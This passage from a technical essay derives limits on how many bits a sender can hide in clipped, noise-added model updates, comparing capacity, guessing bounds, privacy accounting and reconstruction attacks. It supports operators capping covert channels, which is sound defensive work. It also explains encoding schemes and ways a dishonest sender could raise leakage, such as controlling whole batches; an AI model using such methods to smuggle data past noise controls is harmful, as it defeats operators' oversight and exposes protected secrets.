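Radio engineers have long known the same limit. A channel with bandwidth B, signal power P and noise density N₀ (the noise power in each hertz of bandwidth) has a capacity of

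B · log₂(1 + P/(N₀B)) bits per second.

Extra bandwidth gives the sender more independent symbols per second, but it also lets in more noise and leaves less power for each symbol. As the bandwidth B grows, the capacity levels off at (P/N₀) · log₂ e. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding*, a chapter of lecture notes, obtains this limit by replacing log(1 + x) with its upper bound x · log e, the same step that removed d above.

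A radio transmission of T seconds has 2BT real coordinates, which correspond to the d coordinates of the update. Its energy, PT, corresponds to S², and N₀/2 corresponds to the noise variance per coordinate, z²S². Substituting these into the radio limit gives 1/(2z²) · log₂ e, or about 0.72/z² bits, the same as for the update.

Engineers usually express the limit as the minimum energy per bit. Each bit sent reliably needs energy of at least N₀ · ln 2, or 0.693 N₀, however much bandwidth the code uses. In decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio), 0.693 is −1.59 dB.

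Sending one bit in an update takes 2 ln 2 · z²S², or about 1.39 z²S², of squared length, and clipping limits the squared length to S² per round. At z = 0.1, each bit uses 1.4% of that limit, so the sender can transmit about 72 bits per round. At z = 5, a single bit would require about 35 times the limit.

In a simple code called pulse-position modulation, the sender puts the entire length S on one coordinate, leaves the others at zero and encodes the message in the pulse's position. With a hundred million parameters, the position conveys 26.6 bits. At z = 0.1, the pulse is ten standard deviations above zero, while the largest of a hundred million noise draws is usually below six, so the observer can find the pulse almost every time.

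This code uses 37% of the 72 bits available. In principle it approaches the limit as the number of positions grows, but sending 72 bits by position alone would take 2⁷² coordinates, or about five billion trillion. More efficient codes exist, but they need long messages. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender must encode over 60,000 bits together to get the energy per bit down to −1.5 dB, which is still 2% above the minimum, and short messages need noticeably more energy per bit.

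### A proof without d

One can also derive the limit without going through the formula, by an argument in which the number of parameters never appears. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q. If p and q are their densities,

D(P‖Q) = the average of ln(p/q) over outcomes drawn from P.

The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. For an observer deciding whether an outcome came from P or Q, the logarithm of p/q is the weight of evidence that the outcome gives for P over Q, and the divergence is the average of this weight when P is true. The proof that a Gaussian has the greatest entropy used the divergence without naming it.

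Now let Q be the distribution of the exported update when the sender contributes nothing. It is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation zS on every coordinate. If the sender's clipped update is x, the output has the same Gaussian distribution, centred on x instead. The two densities have the same normalising constant, which is the only place where d would enter, and it cancels in their ratio. What is left is

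ln(p/q) = (‖y‖² − ‖y − x‖²)/(2z²S²) = (2x·y − ‖x‖²)/(2z²S²),

where y is the exported update and x·y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. When x is what the sender chose, the average of y is x, so the average of the whole expression is

D = ‖x‖²/(2z²S²).

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives the general rule that the divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Clipping keeps ‖x‖ at or below S, so the divergence D is at most 1/(2z²).

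The last step connects this to mutual information. For any choice of Q,

I(X;Y) = (the average of D over the sender's inputs) − D(P_Y‖Q),

where P_Y is the overall distribution of the output. Information theorists call this identity the golden formula. The subtracted divergence is never negative, so I(X;Y) is at most the average of D, and therefore at most 1/(2z²) nats. Wang, Gao and Calmon (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels*, use the same argument to bound how much a noisy training step can reveal about its data.

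If the sender's inputs are Gaussian with variance S²/d per coordinate, the subtracted term D(P_Y‖Q) is the gap between the limit and the formula. It equals (d/2) · (s − ln(1 + s)) nats. At d = 1 and z = 1, the limit is 0.7213 bits and the formula gives 0.5, so the gap is 0.2213 bits.

The limit is attainable with enough coordinates. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present a theorem by Verdú about channels in which inputs use up a resource and one input uses none. For a parameter update, the resource is squared length, and the zero update uses none. By the theorem, the most information a sender can convey per unit of squared length is the largest ratio of D to squared length among nonzero updates, where D is the divergence of an update's output distribution from that of the zero update. This ratio is 1/(2z²S²) nats for every nonzero update, so no direction in parameter space conveys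 more information per unit of squared length than any other.

This last property requires equally strong noise in every direction. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the divergence bound to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. Each component of the signal then counts in proportion to its square divided by the noise variance in that direction, so a sender would put the whole update where the noise is weakest. If the operators left even one coordinate without noise, there would be no cap on the capacity, however much noise they added to the others.

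### Variance counts, not length

In the argument above, Q is centred on zero, but any other centre would also give a valid bound. Wang and colleagues choose the average update, which gives the smallest one. For a signal f(X) under Gaussian noise with standard deviation m on each coordinate, their lemma states that

I ≤ Var(f(X))/(2m²) nats,

where Var is the average squared distance of the signal from its mean. With m = zS, the bound is 0.72/z² bits multiplied by Var/S². An update's greatest length therefore matters only because it limits the variance. The senders in the next table all stay within S, and all but one of them sometimes or always export an update of exactly that length before noise.

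| What the sender exports before noise | Variance | Limit (bits per round) |
|---|---|---|
| The same full-length update every time | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed full-length update with probability 1%, otherwise zero | 0.0099 S² | 0.007/z² |
| A shared part of length 0.9 S, plus a random part at right angles that brings the length to S | 0.19 S² | 0.14/z² |
| A fixed full-length update or zero, with equal odds | 0.25 S² | 0.18/z² |
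| One of two full-length updates at right angles, with equal odds | 0.5 S² | 0.36/z² |
| One of two opposite full-length updates, with equal odds | S² | 0.72/z² |
| A random point inside the ball of radius S, for large d | almost S² | 0.72/z² |

When the noise is strong in every direction, the lemma is nearly an equality, so these limits are close to the true mutual information. At z = 5, a sender who chooses between only two opposite updates conveys 0.0283 bits, 98% of what the best possible code could convey with a billion parameters.

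The third row resembles honest training. Updates from similar data tend to share a large component, and an observer who can predict that component learns nothing from seeing it. A second version of the lemma formalizes this by counting only the variance that remains given any related information the observer already has, such as most of the training data.

Wang and colleagues tested variance-based bounds on generalization error. They object to bounds based on the maximum gradient length, including the one by Pensia and colleagues, because these have the same value whether the training labels are correct or scrambled. They trained networks on 5,000 images with up to 75% of the labels changed, and both their bound and the measured generalization error rose with the share of changed labels. Both fell when they made the networks wider, which adds parameters, on all three image datasets.

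These results support the trend but not the absolute values. Wang and colleagues had to multiply the bound by 0.0007 to 0.0009 to plot it on the same chart as the measured gap for networks of different widths. The experiments also concern honest training. A dishonest sender can pick updates that average to zero and always have the maximum allowed length, which makes the variance S². An operator who wants a cap on hidden messages must therefore use the clipping norm, and can use the variance only to estimate how much honest updates reveal.

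### The same number in privacy accounting

A privacy accountant is software that tracks privacy loss during training. Accountants based on Rényi differential privacy or zero-concentrated differential privacy already use the quantity 1/(2z²). *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) lists both forms of privacy among several recent alternatives to the standard definition with ε and δ.

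Both rest on the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α greater than 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln(the average of (p/q)^α over outcomes drawn from Q).

A higher order gives more weight to rare outputs that are much more likely under P than under Q. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Rényi differential privacy limits D_α at a chosen order. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced the zero-concentrated version, which covers every order with one parameter, ρ. A procedure satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in a single entry, D_α is at most ρ·α for all α above 1.

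Bun and Steinke show that if changing one entry moves an answer by at most Δ, then adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives

ρ = Δ²/(2σ²),

and that this is exact at every order. They state the result for an answer that is a single number. It carries over to vectors because the noise differs between the two cases only along the line that joins the two answers. To compare an update of full length with an update of zero, set Δ = S and σ = zS. Then ρ = 1/(2z²), which is the capacity limit in nats. An accountant that reports Rényi differential privacy gives α/(2z²) at order α, so one divides by α.

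The agreement extends beyond Gaussian noise. Bun and Steinke prove that any procedure with parameter ρ reveals at most ρn² nats about a dataset of n entries, which is ρ nats for a single entry. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) makes the same link between the two subjects, using mutual information to measure what a trained model leaks and differential privacy to limit it.

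How ρ converts to a capacity depends on what the accountant compares. In Bun and Steinke's definition, one entry replaces another. Two clipped updates can point in opposite directions and lie 2S apart, so Δ = 2S and ρ = 2/z². That converts to 2.89/z² bits, a valid bound but four times as large as necessary. The divergence proof gives the smaller bound because it measures every update from the centre of the ball, which is at most S away. ρ therefore has to be divided by four if the accountant compares one update with another, but needs no adjustment if it compares an update with its absence.

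The more familiar ε is not a measure of information and can differ greatly from it. Bun and Steinke's conversion is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)). With δ set to one in 100,000, and an update compared with its absence, it gives these values:

| z | ρ (nats) | Capacity limit (bits) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 72 | 98 |

At z = 5, someone who read ε as the capacity in nats would overestimate the capacity by a factor of almost fifty. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* shows that more direct calculations can give a lower ε for the same noise. These calculations leave ρ unchanged.

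Values of ε and δ do not cap the capacity without a description of the noise. A procedure that exports the full raw update with probability δ, and nothing otherwise, satisfies the standard definition with ε = 0. If the update is a file of 58 billion random bits and δ is one in 100,000, the observer receives an average of 580,000 bits per round, and a larger file would reveal proportionally more. The number of parameters matters here because the definition allows rare but complete failures. Gaussian noise has no such failures, so its capacity follows from z. An operator who relies on another party's privacy guarantee should therefore ask for z or ρ.

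Recent work on private training also gives a bound that doesn't depend on model size. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) bounds how many bits an attacker can learn about one training record from seeing every intermediate version of a model, even if the attacker has all the other records. The bound depends only on the noise multipliers and the probability of using each record at each step, not on the architecture or parameter count. It applies to mutual information, which is an average. Some stricter measures do involve the dimension, such as the one in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage* (2023).

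## What an observer can recover from the noise

At z = 1, one round can carry up to 0.72 bits. That does not mean that an observer can read 0.72 bits of a message from it without error. Capacity is a long-run rate, which limits how many reliable bits per round a code can deliver when it spreads a long message over many rounds. For a short message or a single round, a more useful figure is the chance that the observer guesses the message correctly. It has an upper bound of its own:

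chance of a correct guess ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/M) + √T/z).

M is the number of equally likely messages, T is the number of rounds and z is the noise multiplier. Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

### One bit in one round

Suppose that z = 1 and that the sender exports a full-length vector to send a 1 and the opposite vector to send a 0. The observer measures the update along the line through both vectors, in units of the noise's standard deviation. The reading is then +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The best guess is 1 if the reading is positive and 0 if it is negative. This guess is wrong when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which happens 16% of the time. The observer is therefore right with probability 0.84, which equals the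 bound, Φ(0 + 1).

Some readings carry more information than others. A reading of +3 is about 400 times as likely after a 1 as after a 0, while a reading of +0.1 is only 1.2 times as likely. A reading carries 0.49 bits on average, and an observer who records only a guess of 0 or 1 keeps 0.37 bits.

The sender has to repeat the bit for six rounds to give the observer a 99% chance of getting it right. Two rounds give only a 92% chance, even though one bit divided by 0.72 bits per round is less than two rounds.

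### Deriving the guessing bound

With more than two messages, the sender and the observer agree on a code that assigns each message m a series of T updates, none longer than S. Joined end to end, these updates form one long vector x_m. Squared lengths add up, so x_m is at most √T·S long. The noise still has standard deviation zS on every coordinate. (The sender fixes the code in advance here. A sender who can see earlier exports and adapt to them is a separate case.)

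Any method of guessing divides the possible outputs into M sets, E₁ to E_M, and the observer guesses m if the output lands in E_m. The proof compares the output distribution for each message with Q, the pure-noise distribution used earlier to derive the capacity limit. Under Q the output still lands in exactly one set, so the probabilities Q(E_m) add up to 1 and average 1/M.

For a message m, let q be the probability that pure noise lands in E_m. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, limits how likely the output is to land in E_m when the sender sends m. Among all sets with probability q under pure noise, the one most likely to contain the output consists of the outputs with the highest likelihood ratio of m to pure noise. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on the reading along the direction of x_m and increases with it, so the best set contains every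 output whose reading exceeds some threshold c. In units of the noise's standard deviation, the reading has mean 0 under pure noise and a mean of at most √T/z when the sender sends m.

Pure noise exceeds c with probability Φ(−c), so c has to be −Φ⁻¹(q). A reading shifted by √T/z exceeds the same threshold with probability

Φ(√T/z − c) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + √T/z).

The last step averages over the M messages. The curve above is concave in q, because enlarging the set adds outputs with lower and lower likelihood ratios. The average of the curve's values is therefore at most its value at the average q. That average is 1/M, which gives the bound.

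If the messages are not equally likely, the probability of the most likely one replaces 1/M. This is the prior guessing probability, the observer's chance of guessing correctly before seeing any update. If the observer gets k tries, for instance by testing passwords on a stolen file, k/M replaces 1/M. With a million tries at a 40-bit secret, an observer without the update has about a one-in-a-million chance of success. One round at z = 1 raises that chance to at most 81 in a million.

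### From one bit to a cryptographic key

The table gives the bound for one round.

| z | One bit (prior 0.5) | 16-bit message (prior 0.000015) | 128-bit key (prior 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.579 | 0.000036 | 4.0 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.00076 | 9.0 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.0011 |

At z = 1, an observer's chance of correctly guessing a 16-bit message is about 0.0008, or about 50 times the prior. Pulse-position modulation, with one coordinate for each of the 65,536 messages, comes close, at about 46 times the prior.

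An observer's chance of guessing a 128-bit cryptographic key is about 10⁻³³, which is about 300,000 times the prior probability but still negligible. At z = 0.1, the observer can recover a 16-bit message from a single round, but the chance of guessing the 128-bit key is about one in 900.

Hayes and colleagues, who use the same kind of bound in their work on reconstructing training data, give the example of a photograph of a car in which the attacker wants only the four digits on the number plate. With 10,000 possibilities, one round at z = 1 raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.01% to at most 0.33%, and 37 rounds could raise it to 99%. The risk therefore depends on the size of the secret, and noise that protects a key for hundreds of rounds might protect a yes-or-no answer for only a few.

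### How many rounds a message takes

Solving the bound for T gives the minimum number of rounds for a chance p of a correct guess:

T ≥ z² · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1/M))².

For a 99% chance of recovering the 128-bit key with z = 1, this is (2.326 + 13.056)² = 236.6, so the observer needs at least 237 rounds. Dividing 128 bits by the capacity limit gives 178 rounds. The next table compares these two figures for other message lengths.

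| Message | Rounds from dividing by capacity | Minimum rounds for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 6 |
| 16 bits | 23 | 43 |
| 128 bits | 178 | 237 |
| 1,000 bits | 1,387 | 1,556 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 1,386,295 | 1,391,762 |

Capacity accurately predicts the number of rounds needed for very long messages but underestimates it for short ones. The number of rounds scales with the square of the noise level z, so the key would take at least 5,916 rounds at z = 5.

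An observer's chance of guessing the key is close to zero for the first hundred rounds, and most of the rise comes in the next hundred, so stopping early does not yield a proportional share of the key.

| Rounds at z = 1 | Greatest chance of guessing the key |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.000000001 |
| 100 | 0.001 |
| 150 | 0.21 |
| 178 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.86 |
| 237 | 0.99 |

(A sender could instead send the key in pieces, and the observer would then get the first few bits early. The table is for guessing the whole key.)

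Radio engineers have asked the same question in terms of the energy needed to send k bits with unlimited time and bandwidth. *Minimum Energy to Send k Bits Through the Gaussian Channel* (Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdu, 2011) shows that a sender who gets no feedback must encode at least a million bits together to bring the energy per bit down to −1.57 decibels, which is 0.5% above the theoretical minimum of −1.59 decibels. In the table above, a million-bit message takes 0.4% more rounds than its length divided by the capacity.

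The agreement is no coincidence. Yang, Durisi and Polyanskiy (2015), in *Minimum Energy to Send k Bits Over Multiple-Antenna Fading Channels*, explain that the 2011 limit comes from comparing the received signal with pure noise, as in the proof above. They also restate its formula for the longest message that a given energy can deliver. In the notation used here, with t = Φ⁻¹(p), it is

ln M = T/(2z²) − t·√T/z + ½ · ln(T/(2z²)) + a remainder that stays bounded.

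The first two terms also follow from the guessing bound. For large x, the tail probability Φ(−x) shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2), so ln M is roughly half the square of (√T/z − t), and expanding the square gives both terms. The first term is the number of rounds times the capacity limit. The second is the reduction needed for reliability, because the noise varies from one message to the next and the code has to allow for worse noise than usual. This reduction grows only with the square root of T, so in a long message it is small relative to the first term. At 237 rounds with z = 1 it is large, taking 52 bits from the first term's 171.

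Yang and colleagues add that for many channels the minimum energy per bit does not change if the sender accepts a fixed error rate. If the sender tolerates a 10% chance of failure instead of 1%, sending the key takes at least 206 rounds instead of 237, but the long-run rate does not increase.

The minimum of 237 rounds is also close to what a sender could achieve. MIT OpenCourseWare gives an upper bound on the error rate of pulse-position modulation, and by that bound 240 rounds would be enough to send the key. The code needs 2¹²⁸ coordinates, far more than any model has, but random directions in a space of several billion dimensions are so nearly perpendicular that they would work almost as well. Decoding would mean comparing the exports with 2¹²⁸ candidates, which no computer can do. A practical sender would therefore need a more structured code and probably more rounds. The 237-round minimum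 holds however much computing power the observer has.

### Why the chance can grow by more than the capacity suggests

A single round at z = 1 carries at most 0.72 bits, yet it can multiply the chance of guessing the key by 300,000, or about 2¹⁸. That increase seems to require about 18 bits, which is more than the channel can carry.

The two figures are averages of different quantities. Mutual information is the average weight of evidence for the true message, taken over the outputs that usually occur. For a full-length update at z = 1, this weight has a mean of 0.5 nats and a standard deviation of 1 nat, so in a typical round the output is less than twice as likely under the true key as under pure noise. To pick one key out of 2¹²⁸, the observer needs a reading beyond 13 standard deviations, where the output is at least 280,000 times as likely under the true key as under pure noise. Such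 readings account for the large multiple, but they occur about once in 10³³ rounds, so they add almost nothing to the mutual information.

This also means that capacity alone gives a weak guarantee about guessing. Fano's inequality is the standard way to turn a limit on mutual information into a limit on guessing. For a large number of equally likely messages, it says that

p · log₂ M − h(p) ≤ I,

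where p is the chance of a correct guess, I is the mutual information in bits and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With I = 0.72 bits and a 128-bit key, p can be as high as 0.6%. Some channels come close to that. A channel that reveals the whole key in one round out of 178 and nothing in the others conveys 0.72 bits per round on average. An operator who knew only the capacity could not rule out such a channel. The guessing bound does rule it out, because it uses the shape of the Gaussian noise as well as the average.

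### The same comparison in data reconstruction

In the attack Hayes and colleagues consider, the attacker sees the noised gradients of DP-SGD, knows every training example but one, and has a list of candidates for the missing example. They define a "blow-up function" as the greatest probability an event can have when the missing example is in the data, among events whose probability without it is at most κ. If κ is the prior guessing probability, the function is an upper bound on the probability of a correct reconstruction.

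For DP-SGD, the comparison reduces to two Gaussians in T dimensions, with one dimension per training step. The first is centred on zero. If every step uses the missing example, the second is centred on a vector of T ones, which has length √T. With noise multiplier z, this is the test between a shifted and an unshifted Gaussian from the derivation above. If each step instead uses the example with probability q, the second distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, and Hayes and colleagues estimate the bound by simulation.

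*Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact formula when every step uses the example, 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − κ) − √T/z), which can be rearranged into the guessing bound.

Hayes and colleagues compared their bound with two from *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, both based on mutual information and Fano's inequality. The first puts a simple upper limit on the mutual information, and the second estimates it by simulation. The comparison covers one step that uses every example. They reported the attacker's advantage over the prior, which the next table converts to the chance of a correct guess. The last column comes from the exact formula.

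| Candidates | z | Fano, simple | Fano, simulated | Hayes and colleagues | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.390 | 0.389 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.086 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.085 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

The bounds from mutual information become looser as the number of candidates grows. At z = 1, the simulated bound is too high by about a sixth for 10 candidates and by a factor of more than two for 100. For a key with 2¹²⁸ candidates, the bound is 0.6%, while the actual value is 10⁻³³.

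For 100 candidates, the simulated results in the table are slightly below the exact values, but an upper bound should not be below them. Kaissis and colleagues note that the simulation is accurate only as the number of samples approaches infinity and is impractical for very small priors. An operator who clips and noises every exported update can avoid the problem by using the exact formula.

An older bound, which Hayes and colleagues quote, also has a simple formula:

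exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √(T/(2z²)))²),

or 1 if the second root exceeds the first. Their experiments with ten candidates make it look poor, because at moderate noise it often allows a 100% chance. It does much better for unlikely secrets. For the key at z = 1 it gives 1.1 × 10⁻³³, only about 20% above the exact bound.

### Attacks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

An upper bound might be far above what an attacker could achieve, so Hayes and colleagues also built an attack to test it. At each step, the attacker computes the clipped gradient that each candidate would have produced. The attacker then subtracts the known examples' gradients from the noised gradient and takes the dot product of the remainder with each candidate's gradient. Each dot product is the reading along one direction from the derivation. The attacker guesses the candidate with the highest total over all steps.

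Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took a classifier already trained on a larger collection and trained its last layer on 500 photographs for 100 steps, using all 500 in each step. They ran the attack 10,000 times with ten candidates, so a blind guess would be right 10% of the time. They chose noise levels to give privacy parameters ε of 1, 10 and 100, at which the classifier's accuracy was 62%, 89% and 91%, compared with 94% without noise. In all three settings, the attack's success rate was very close to the bound.

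The remaining tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a small network of 7,960 parameters. As the list grew from 2 candidates to 2,048, both the attack's success rate and the bound fell. The bound remained fairly tight up to 1,024 candidates when ε was below 10. With less noise and longer lists, the attack fell further below the bound. One possible reason is that honest gradients are not an ideal code. In one step at z = 1, an observer has an 84% chance of identifying the right candidate of two if their gradients point in opposite directions, but 76% if the gradients are at right angles.

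When Hayes and colleagues widened the network to 79,600 and then 796,000 parameters, the attack succeeded about as often as before. This agrees with the guessing bound, which does not contain d.

With a clipping norm of 0.1, every gradient was long enough to be clipped, and the attack came close to the bound. The attack did worse with a clipping norm of 1 because the average gradient length was only between 0.5 and 0.9. The bound assumes that an update's length equals the clipping norm, so it overstates what an observer learns from shorter updates. However, a dishonest sender can always send an update of that length.

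The attack also depended on knowing the other training examples. When the attacker did not subtract their gradients, the success rate fell slightly with 4 other examples, and the attack failed completely with 128. This is somewhat reassuring for honest data owners, since few real attackers know every record but one. It is less relevant to a deliberate message, because a sender can choose directions in which the rest of the update is small or predictable.

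The effect of the sampling rate q shows why ε is a poor guide to what an attacker can recover. Hayes and colleagues held ε at 4, δ at one in 100,000 and the number of steps at 100. They varied q and adjusted the noise to match. With ten candidates, the results at the two ends were roughly these:

| Probability of using each example in a step | Bound on the chance of a correct guess | Success rate of the attack |
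|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Two training runs with the same ε and δ can differ by a factor of about two in how often an attacker succeeds. Kaissis and colleagues explain that one pair of ε and δ fixes only one point on the curve relating false alarms to correct detections, and the two runs' curves differ elsewhere. Reconstruction with ten candidates depends on the point on that curve where the false-alarm rate is 10%.

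An attacker without a list of candidates does much worse. Hayes and colleagues also ran attacks that start from random pixels and adjust them until their gradients match the observed ones. These began to work well only at some ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. At high ε, an attacker who saw only the finished model did worse still, by orders of magnitude, even after training 40,000 other models to prepare. Seeing exported updates is closer to seeing the gradients than to seeing only the finished model, because the observer sees every round separately.

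### A separate limit for each secret

The operator can use the guessing bound to set the noise by deciding how likely an observer may become to guess a given secret and working backwards to z. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of this kind. Its example is a trading company that wants to train a code-completion model on its own code without revealing one team's algorithms to another. For each secret, the company states the highest prior probability p of a correct guess and the highest probability r it will accept after training. A trading algorithm can have a stricter limit than a file-handling utility.

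The definition is weaker than differential privacy because it hides only the content of a secret, not its existence or which files contain it. Ganesh and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when the organisation that trains the model also owns the data. They admit that the hardest part may be deciding what counts as a secret and finding every file that contains it. If a company overlooks a copy of a secret algorithm, that copy has no planned protection.

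The training method uses a linear program to choose how often to sample each file, so that secrets that appear in many files do not need extra noise. Compared with training on the unprocessed dataset, it reduced the noise by a factor of about 8 and the test loss by about 7.5%.

The paper's preferred tool for checking the limits was the blow-up function, which gives the tightest possible answer, but rounding errors made it too unstable to use in some settings. The paper instead used a generalisation of Fano's inequality, which needs only the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs for different versions of the secret. This is safe but can be very loose. At z = 1, two opposite full-length updates have a divergence of 2 nats, and for a 128-bit key the inequality then allows a 2.4% chance of a correct guess after one round, whereas the exact bound is 10⁻³³. For updates with the same Gaussian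 noise in every round, the exact bound takes one line of code if the software computes Φ and Φ⁻¹ accurately for very small probabilities.

### Maximal leakage

The observer's chance of guessing the secret can grow by a multiple that depends on the secret. At z = 1, this multiple is 1.7 for one bit, 50 for a 16-bit message and 300,000 for a 128-bit key. The Bayes capacity is the upper limit on the multiple across all possible secrets, and its logarithm is called the maximal leakage. The capacity equals the integral, over all outputs, of the highest probability density that any permitted update gives to each output.

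Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2024) work out the integral for clipped updates with Gaussian noise in *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning*. The permitted updates fill a ball with a radius of 1/z standard deviations of the noise. The update that gives an output the highest density is the output itself if it lies inside the ball, and otherwise the nearest point on the ball's surface. With many parameters, outputs inside the ball contribute almost nothing to the integral.

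The outside contributes exactly the average of

(1 + 1/(z·‖N‖))^(d−1),

where N is a vector of d independent Gaussians with variance 1. The length of N is close to √d, so this is roughly (1 + 1/(z√d))^d, which is close to e^(√d/z) when d is large. A more careful expansion puts the maximal leakage at about √d/z − 1/(4z²) nats when d z² is large. Unlike the capacity, it keeps growing with the number of parameters. The table gives both for z = 1.

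| Parameters | Capacity bound (bits) | Maximal leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 14 |
| 1 million | 0.72 | 1,442 |
| 3.62 billion | 0.72 | 86,800 |

For a secret of ordinary size, the multiple is far below the last figure. For M equally likely messages, the guessing bound limits the multiple to roughly e^(√(2 ln M)/z). This can reach e^(√d/z) only if ln M is at least about d/2, which means a secret of at least about 0.72 bits per parameter. For the robot model with 3.62 billion parameters, that is a file of about 330 megabytes. The chance of guessing such a file blindly is 2^(−2.6 billion), which remains practically zero even when multiplied by 2^86,800.

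Maximal leakage matters to an operator who needs to limit the factor by which seeing the update raises the chance of guessing a secret, without assuming anything about how unlikely the secret was. It would also matter if one extremely improbable success did enough damage to outweigh its rarity. An operator who can estimate the prior guessing probability gets a much better answer from the guessing bound.

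In the theorem as Biswas and colleagues print it, the first term is twice as large as it should be. With unlimited noise nothing leaks, so the Bayes' capacity must be 1, but the printed formula gives 2. Their proof contains the missing factor of ½. They also clip each of a network's R layers to length 1 and then use a ball of radius R, although the whole update can be at most √R long. Their values are therefore too high, so the upper bound still holds but is looser than necessary.

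Researchers tested whether the Bayes' capacity predicts real attacks better than ε does. They trained a network of 13,700 parameters on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and used a well-known attack to reconstruct the images from noised gradients. They compared Gaussian noise with von Mises-Fisher noise, which changes only an update's direction. At the same ε, the two kinds of noise protected the images to different degrees. For example, Gaussian noise allowed better reconstructions at ε = 173. The reconstruction errors were similar when both kinds of noise had the same Bayes' capacity.

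This supports using the Bayes' capacity to compare different kinds of noise, though only for one attack on one small network. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that a lower Bayes' capacity does not always mean a larger reconstruction error. The comparison is also less useful to an operator who has already chosen Gaussian noise and a fixed model, because the capacity, the guessing bound and the maximal leakage then all improve as z rises.

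## Whose length is clipped and whose noise counts

The bounds so far assume that the sender's whole contribution is at most S long and that the observer faces noise with standard deviation zS. Many real systems use S and z differently. Some clip each training example separately, and others add noise only after summing updates from many machines. The number that belongs in the formulas is then the effective noise multiplier,

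z_eff = σ/L,

where L is the greatest length of whatever the sender controls, and σ is the standard deviation, on each coordinate, of the noise that the observer cannot predict or subtract. The proofs of the capacity formula and the guessing bound still hold with L in place of S and σ in place of zS. In both, z_eff therefore replaces z, and the limit becomes 0.72/z_eff² bits per round. Honest contributions from elsewhere do not count as noise, because a cautious analysis assumes that the observer knows them. An advertised z can be thousands of times larger than z_eff.

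### Clipping each example

DP-SGD clips the gradient of each of the m examples in a batch and adds noise to the sum. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (van Dijk and Nguyen, 2023) explains that the aim is to hide whether the data included one particular example. The right number for that purpose is z, because one example contributes at most S to the sum.

A sender who controls the whole batch can make all m gradients point the same way. Their sum then has length mS, while the noise still has standard deviation zS, so z_eff is z/m. The table shows the effect for a model with a million parameters at z = 1, with the guessing bound for one round in the last column.

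| Examples the sender controls | z_eff | Capacity bound (bits) | Greatest chance of guessing a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 9.0 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 16 | 0.063 | 185 | 0.998 |
| 256 | 0.0039 | 45,800 | almost 1 |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 2.1 million | almost 1 |

With 4,096 examples, the signal variance on each coordinate can be almost 17 times the noise variance, so the number of parameters matters again. The bound would be about 54,000 bits for a model with ten thousand parameters and 11.2 million bits for one with a hundred million. The shortcut 0.72/z_eff² gives 12.1 million bits, nearly six times the bound for the model in the table.

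The limit is much lower for honest data. If the 4,096 gradients vary independently, their variances add up, and the limit for the whole batch is about 2,950 bits, or 0.72 bits per example. Similarly, Bun and Steinke prove a general limit that grows with the square of the number of entries, but only in proportion to that number if the entries are independent. For independent groups of entries, it grows with the number of groups times the square of the group size.

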